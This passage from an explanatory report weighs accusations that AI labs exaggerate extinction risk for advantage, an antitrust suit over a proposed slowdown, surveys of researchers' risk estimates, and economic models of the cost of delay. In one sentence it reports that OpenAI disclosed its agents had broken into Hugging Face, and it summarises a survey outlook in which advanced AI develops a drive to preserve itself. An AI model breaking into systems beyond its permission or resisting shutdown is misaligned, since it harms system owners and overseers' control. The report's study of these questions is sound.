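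This is a reasonable test of sincerity, and Anthropic partly passed it in November when it postponed training its next model. But the test is too strict in one respect, because a company that sincerely fears a race will still want a law, since its own restraint does not bind its rivals. Both an honest company and a scheming one would ask for regulation, so the details of the rules are better evidence of sincerity.

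A rule captured by large companies would burden small companies more than large ones. California's SB 53 does nearly the opposite, putting its main duties on the largest developers. Rules that require developers to keep control of a model after release are a greater threat to open-model companies of any size. In June 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic's real aim was to suppress cheap open models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepted that Amodei believes what he writes, but noted that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

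His most specific criticism was of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who work beside its staff and have the same skills, but earn a fifth of that, will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much as the staff, he expected the money to come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

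Later reports gave critics more reason to question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR, the evaluator Amodei first suggested, says it takes no money from AI companies. But according to the magazine, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. None of this shows that METR or Accenture would hide a bad result, but it strengthens Karpf's case for government oversight backed by serious fines.

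The charge of regulatory capture can therefore support either fewer rules or tougher ones. Sacks wanted to leave more to the market and the courts. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

Chinese critics saw an attempt to control the rules for the whole world. Beijing said the slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the proposed agreement to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China has an obvious interest in making this accusation. But Amodei's essay did propose keeping advanced chips from China and preserving the American lead, which supports the accusation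 on that point.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the United States. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable than they would have been under competition.

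The alleged agreement happened in public. Amodei published his essay, and according to the lawsuit the other three leaders agreed with it the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when employees of several labs signed a statement that mentioned "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding among themselves that "competition is too dangerous", a phrase from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounded as worried about AI as the companies, saying it could "kill us all" if private deals between powerful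 companies controlled its safety.

There is little public evidence of a conspiracy. The July signatories were employees who asked the government to act, and Musk's endorsement was three words long. Even if the subscribers won, that would not show that the warnings were insincere, since rivals can break competition law with good intentions.

The lawsuit does point to a real danger, since companies that agree to develop more slowly could spend less on research while charging customers the same price. The antitrust exemption Amodei wanted would cover only certain conversations about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

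### What companies lobby for

Lobbying can reveal more than essays do, because lobbyists deal with particular clauses. In an interview for One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton complained that technology companies always say they favour regulation as long as it does not interfere with innovation, and then dislike every actual regulation.

OpenAI's record fits this description fairly well. In June 2023 TIME reported that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

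Other industries have behaved similarly. American advertisers spent years calling for a federal privacy law, then opposed the bill Congress drafted because its limits on collecting data would hurt targeted advertising. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* notes that the federal law still has not passed four years later.

This record fits better with labs preferring mild rules that they helped to write than with labs frightening lawmakers into writing strict ones, because a lab that wanted strict rules would not have worked to weaken them. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* similarly suggested in September 2026 that Amodei's plan might be meant to head off government regulation while opposition to AI was growing in Congress and among voters.

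### What the warners stood to lose

The warnings are much older than the companies. Wiener gave his in 1960, when he had no AI product to sell, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* more than a year before OpenAI was founded. The labs therefore did not invent the fear for commercial reasons, though they may have found it useful later.

Some people also gave up money or power after coming to share the concern about AI risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic while the company's value was rising quickly. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on the governance of advanced AI, although he stayed on as chair.

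Hinton is the most famous example but a poor one. He told One Decision that the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth was "a myth". He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program well, and that the wish to speak freely affected only the exact timing. Google had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but he declined because he thought anyone who takes a company's money will end up censoring himself.

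The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in September 2026 that the usual theory of regulatory capture does not explain the calls for a slowdown. In that theory, an established firm wants rules that hold back its competitors while it carries on as before. A good reason to agree with Tabarrok is that a pause would hold back the leading labs first, since they have the most advanced models, and give their competitors time to catch up. The argument is weaker for a slowdown that comes with licences and export controls, which could hold back those competitors too.

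Tabarrok's colleague Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agreed that capture was the wrong explanation. He thought that Amodei, Altman and Musk, all already rich, each sincerely believed the others could not be trusted with very powerful AI. He concluded that people should believe their claims of altruistic motives, even though selfish interests would lead them to act the same way. This explanation is plausible but not very comforting, because someone who is sure that only he can be trusted may be harder to restrain than someone who just wants money. Cowen hoped the leading companies would roughly tie.

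### Companies that play down the risk

Companies' interests can lead them to hide dangers as well as exaggerate them, and tobacco and energy companies hid dangers for decades. Hinton believes that many people at the large AI companies understand the risks well but play them down in public, though he made an exception for Hassabis. He told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that short-term profits were driving the owners, while researchers mostly followed their curiosity.

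Hinton was describing his impression of former colleagues, which is informed but hard to check. OpenAI whistleblowers made a more concrete complaint in 2024, when they told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to profit from fear would have had little reason to prevent such warnings.

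The people who accuse the labs of self-interest have interests too. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI, and in September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Gomez runs a smaller competitor of the companies he called a cartel. Sacks is a technology investor, and according to Nonzero, he and other Silicon Valley figures resisted an executive order in May on reviewing powerful models before release. The reviews would have been voluntary and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so it is hard to see how it could have led to regulatory capture.

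### When a motive should lower trust

A motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. Someone who sells fire extinguishers may be the first to notice that a building is on fire. The motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word, because it affects how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

Suppose a person thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that an independent expert would warn about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The expert's warning should raise the person's estimate to 50%. A company that profits from alarm might warn about 90% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 11%. The company's interest makes its warning very weak evidence, but the person has no reason to go below the original 10%. The same reasoning applies to a chip maker's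 claim that there is nothing to worry about.

Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more trust. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could have contradicted a false account. Anthropic's figures on how much AI speeds up its research deserve more caution, since they flatter the company and outsiders cannot easily check them. Caution is most useful with proposed remedies, because even a sincere executive will find it easier to think of rules that his own company already follows.

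### Attention to present harm

The distraction charge comes mainly from researchers who study what AI is already doing to people. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction narrative a diversion in June 2023 and said some of the people spreading it were investing heavily in AI companies. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that the corporations controlling AI were a greater danger than the prospect of conscious machines. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. He listed harms he thought it obscured, including biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use.

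Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Few people disagree with this in principle, so the dispute is about whether attention to one kind of harm, present or future, reduces attention to the other.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that the warnings had distracted from present harms, and mostly found none. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had grown or held steady as talk of extinction increased. Investment in generative AI had also soared, but the researchers thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than fear. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it cannot show how much attention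 present harms would have received without the warnings. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the question of motive applies to this study too.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in all, and nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited people through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

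The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

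The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The same headlines also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first study, and had no clear effect on those ratings in the third. If attention were a fixed quantity, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

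One result in the second study suggested a distracting effect. People who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by chance, so they applied a stricter standard. This result narrowly missed it. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Reading a few such headlines probably has little or no distracting effect.

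Critics such as Gebru were mostly worried about how the press and legislatures divide their attention, which the experiment did not test. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so their answers cannot show the effect of years of coverage. They could also rate every risk as very worrying, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has time for only so many bills. If stories about extinction crowd out stories about biased software, the harm comes from the stories that never get published, and an experiment that gives people the headlines cannot detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

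A British House of Lords committee called fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and that there were no good early-warning signs of one.

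## What surveys of AI researchers show

Both sides of the dispute have claimed that the experts agree with them. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) began with a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected human-level machines this century. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (May 2015) objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who disagreed with them.

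The surveys partly support both sides. In the largest survey that included questions about extinction, from 2023, 68% of researchers thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### Etzioni's one question

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article with the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". His evidence was a survey of AAAI fellows, whom the association honours for long and significant work in the field. The research group AI Impacts, which runs surveys of its own, summarised it in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. That March, AAAI had sent 193 fellows a single anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, or 41%:

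- in the next 10 years: none;
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people);
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people);
- never: 25% (20 people).

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and on that reading 92.5% of the fellows saw nothing to worry about.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked respondents about danger. They suggested he could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI risk as evidence that experts were not worried.

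The same numbers could support opposite headlines because the fellows had only said when they expected superintelligence. Etzioni's conclusion of "no threat" assumed that a danger more than 25 years away is not a threat, which few people would accept about climate change. Dafoe and Russell's suggested headline would not have shown that the fellows were worried either, since a person can expect superintelligence and look forward to it. Etzioni's data did show that hardly any of these fellows thought superintelligence was close. That would have been a good reply to someone who claimed it was close, but Bostrom had not claimed that. In his published response, Etzioni defended the value of his data without addressing the objection that he had asked the wrong question.

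### Expected dates and expected harm

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed three groups in 2012 and 2013: people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) replied. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040 to 2050. Respondents gave about a one-in-three chance that this would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

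The sample was weak. At one of the conferences, on building general intelligence, 64% of delegates replied, about twice the overall rate, and they tended to expect general intelligence sooner than the other respondents did. But the concern extended beyond enthusiasts. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

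AI Impacts has run the best series of surveys. Dafoe helped with the first, according to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so one party to the dispute with Etzioni also had a hand in collecting better data. The organisers wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, using two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and adding three more and a journal in 2023. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and called this high-level machine intelligence. They also asked people to assume that such machines would exist one day, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the results:

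| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even odds that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even odds that machines can do every job better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed in the six years between the first and second surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the third, little more than a year later. ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. The organisers added more conferences in 2023, but this does not explain the change, because researchers who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else.

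Researchers did not become more afraid as the forecast date moved closer. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. These surveys suggest that researchers' views on timing and danger can change independently, whereas Etzioni had treated a distant date as a sign that researchers saw no danger.

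Many researchers came to value safety work more. The share who thought society should give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most respondents in 2023 also rated Russell's problem, that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, as very important or among the most important in the field. Yet they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. That is close to the old position of Andrew Ng, who compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars, though few of them would have considered it so remote.

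### How the wording changes the answers

As the table shows, researchers in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task better than people about 70 years before they could do every job better. This is puzzling because a job is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers were so far apart. Before asking about all jobs, they had asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, which may have made complete automation seem harder.

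The 2047 date is much less precise than it looks, partly because the answers depended on how the question was asked. The organisers asked some people how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and others how likely it was by certain years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. To get a single date, the organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pointed out that fitting and averaging both require judgement.

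Wording also affects the estimates of danger. Besides the question about good and bad outcomes, the 2023 organisers gave each person one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out in full:

- How likely are future AI advances to cause this? The median answer was 5%.
- How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause this? The median was 10%.
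- How likely are future AI advances to cause this within the next 100 years? The median was 5%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Different people answered each question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the group was. Mentioning a particular cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

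Gizmodo wrongly reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The median answer to the question about losing control was 10%, and all three questions included futures in which people survive but are disempowered. AI Impacts accepts that many respondents may not have been thinking of literal extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who was baffled by the extinction statement, refused to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The second objection is fair for the question about good and bad outcomes, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible would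 still have to say how dangerous they would be. But the three questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

People may also be bad at expressing very small chances. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, before answering. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is plausible, especially for people who work with probabilities, but nobody has tested it on them.

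### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not reply. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

To prevent this, the organisers offered a payment and described the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They had no obvious reason to volunteer out of fear, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

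This makes it unlikely that campaigners produced the result, though the researchers who replied may differ in other ways from those who didn't. Women were less likely to reply than men and expected less extreme outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, which would make the expected dates too early.

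A self-selected sample can produce a much higher estimate of the risk. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a version of the first extinction question. Their average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists other possible reasons for the gap, including changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI. But people who attend such an event are probably much more worried than average.

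### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

A team at University College London instead asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), Karanam reported that only about 3% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs.

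This is consistent with the 5% median from AI Impacts. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control, and smaller groups mentioned advanced AI, general safety or disempowerment. Together these categories could account for up to 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison. Still, the UCL survey is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' main concern.

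Other experts think AI could cause serious harm soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if AI developers and governments carried on as usual, and for five even with practical precautions. But the study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused, so its figures don't show how likely extinction is.

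In the newest survey, the news site Cybernews questioned only 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40% wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently citing the same survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

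In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Support for a slowdown may well have grown since, but the two surveys used different questions. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of nearly ten points.

About 64% of the Cybernews respondents thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As in 2023, more researchers were optimistic than pessimistic, with 48.5% expecting AI's long-term effect to be good and 29% expecting it to be bad. Many of the optimists must also have thought such a risk plausible.

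AI researchers sometimes disagree too widely for an average estimate to mean much. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the likelihood at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

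### Does learning about the danger make researchers worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why experts disagree so much. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers.

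Field found that respondents' beliefs clustered into two outlooks. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But the groups overlapped. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

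Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. (Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates how much respondents knew.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

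Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This is possible, but familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers about whether the risks are overstated.

The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety or make a career of it. This is a serious problem for Field's study because most of its safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded it. They knew the terms because of their work, and had presumably chosen that work partly because they were worried. Asked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A small group like this can produce much of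 a weak correlation even if reading about safety never changes anyone's mind.

Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use his reasoning to argue that people worry because they do not understand how AI works, but neither correlation can show that ignorance causes anyone's opinion.

Field's experiment is better evidence about cause. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of the effect of years of familiarity.

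The AI Impacts surveys support a weaker version of Field's claim. Researchers who had thought more about machines smarter than people gave somewhat higher chances of extremely bad outcomes, though this too could be because worried people think about the subject more. Bengio says he understood Russell's argument in 2019 and still looked the other way, which suggests that knowing the ideas is not enough to make someone take them seriously. LeCun has debated them many times without becoming worried. Teaching researchers about AI safety would probably reduce some misunderstandings, but there is little reason to expect it to end the disagreement.

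### Forecasts about machines nobody has built

Knowing how current systems work does not make AI researchers good forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a famous open problem. Three years later, AI was proving new theorems. If they were so wrong about an ability only a few years away, they probably know even less about whether a superintelligence would obey people.

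Experienced forecasters are not clearly a better source than AI researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, and may not be as good at judging a new technology over the rest of the century.

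Respondents may not be forecasting the same thing. The Cybernews survey gave all of them the same definition of artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Even so, 22% said it already existed, while 52% thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. When experts disagree this much about systems they can already use, their average prediction about later ones is at best a rough guide.

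## How much delay would cost

Whether to slow down depends on both how likely a catastrophe is and what people would lose by waiting. If AI could cure most diseases, some people would die waiting for the cures. But if AI might also kill everyone, waiting could save far more people, provided somebody uses the time to make AI safer. A rough calculation can compare the two losses.

### A break-even calculation

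The simplest version counts only people who are alive now. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die each year, and s the share of those deaths that successful AI would prevent. Let r be the fall in the probability of extinction that one year's delay buys. On average the delay saves r × N lives and costs s × D lives, so it breaks even when:

r × N = s × D

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If AI would prevent every death (s = 1), r has to be 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.73 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths (s = 0.1), r has to be about 0.07 points. These inputs are illustrative, especially s, because an s of 1 would mean an end to ageing, accidents and murder as well as disease.

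The share of the risk that a delay must remove depends on how large the risk is. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. At 5%, a year's delay would have to remove about a seventh of the risk if s is 1. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. If they are right and s is 1, even removing the whole risk would save fewer people than die in a year, so a year's delay could not save as many present lives as it loses. But if s is 0.1, removing a fifth of that risk would be enough.

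The calculation also treats every death as equally bad. Suppose AI gives the people it saves ten more years each, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Each death from extinction then counts four times as much, and the break-even r falls to a quarter of what it was.

Counting future generations lowers the required r much further, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's delay would affect few of them. If 100 billion people will live in the future and count as much as those alive today, r has to be only about 0.06 points even when s is 1. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that AI might have reduced, such as an engineered pandemic. Any extinction risk this adds reduces r by the same amount and threatens the same future people.

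Counting the higher incomes that a delay would postpone, by contrast, raises the break-even r. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used a typical American estimate that values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million. Average spending was about $40,000 a year. If a delay cost each person a tenth of one year's spending, or $4,000, it would add only 0.04 percentage points. If growth started a year late and everyone stayed $4,000 a year behind for 40 years, it would add 1.6 points, more than all the preventable deaths add.

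| What counts | Break-even r if s is 1 | Break-even r if s is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives, all equal | 0.73 points | 0.07 points |
| Ten years gained per death prevented, 40 lost per person in an extinction | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| Present lives and 100 billion future people | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| Present lives and $4,000 a year for 40 years | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |

If delay doesn't improve safety, r is zero and waiting only postpones the benefits, however many future people there are. If delay lets a more reckless developer take the lead, r is negative and waiting also increases the risk.

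### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The table counts the $4,000 the same in every year, but people who are already rich gain less from extra money. Jones showed how much this matters by asking how long people should keep using AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year, compared with the usual 2% in the United States, but brings a constant chance of extinction for as long as they use it.

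Each further year of using AI raises incomes but puts everyone's life at risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and need the extra money less. In Jones's model, they should stop using AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of spending. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the ratio is 10, so people should use AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of spending to ten. With a 2% risk, the ratio is five, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so they should never start. Jones made up both risks to show how the trade-off works.

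How soon the value of life reaches ten depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If each is worth a quarter as much as the one before, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have run a 2% risk.

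In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when people first use the AI. Jones worked out the largest risk worth taking. He also considered AI that brings infinite income immediately, and AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite income | Infinite income, half the deaths |
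|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling and the average American is already six sevenths of the way there. Someone who could jump from there to the ceiling should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Jones's figure is half that because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain without the risk.

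Longer lives do not run into this ceiling, because a second century of life can be as good as the first, while a billionaire gains very little from another billion dollars. Extinction and ordinary death also both take away the rest of a person's life, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other. That is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk in the middle row from 4.9% to 29%.

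Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI does. If AI only makes people richer, it pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in Jones's example rises above 90%, because all the future generations would live longer too, and partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore tried a simpler case with a fixed number of births, and found that doubling everyone's lifespan could still justify a risk of up to 50%.

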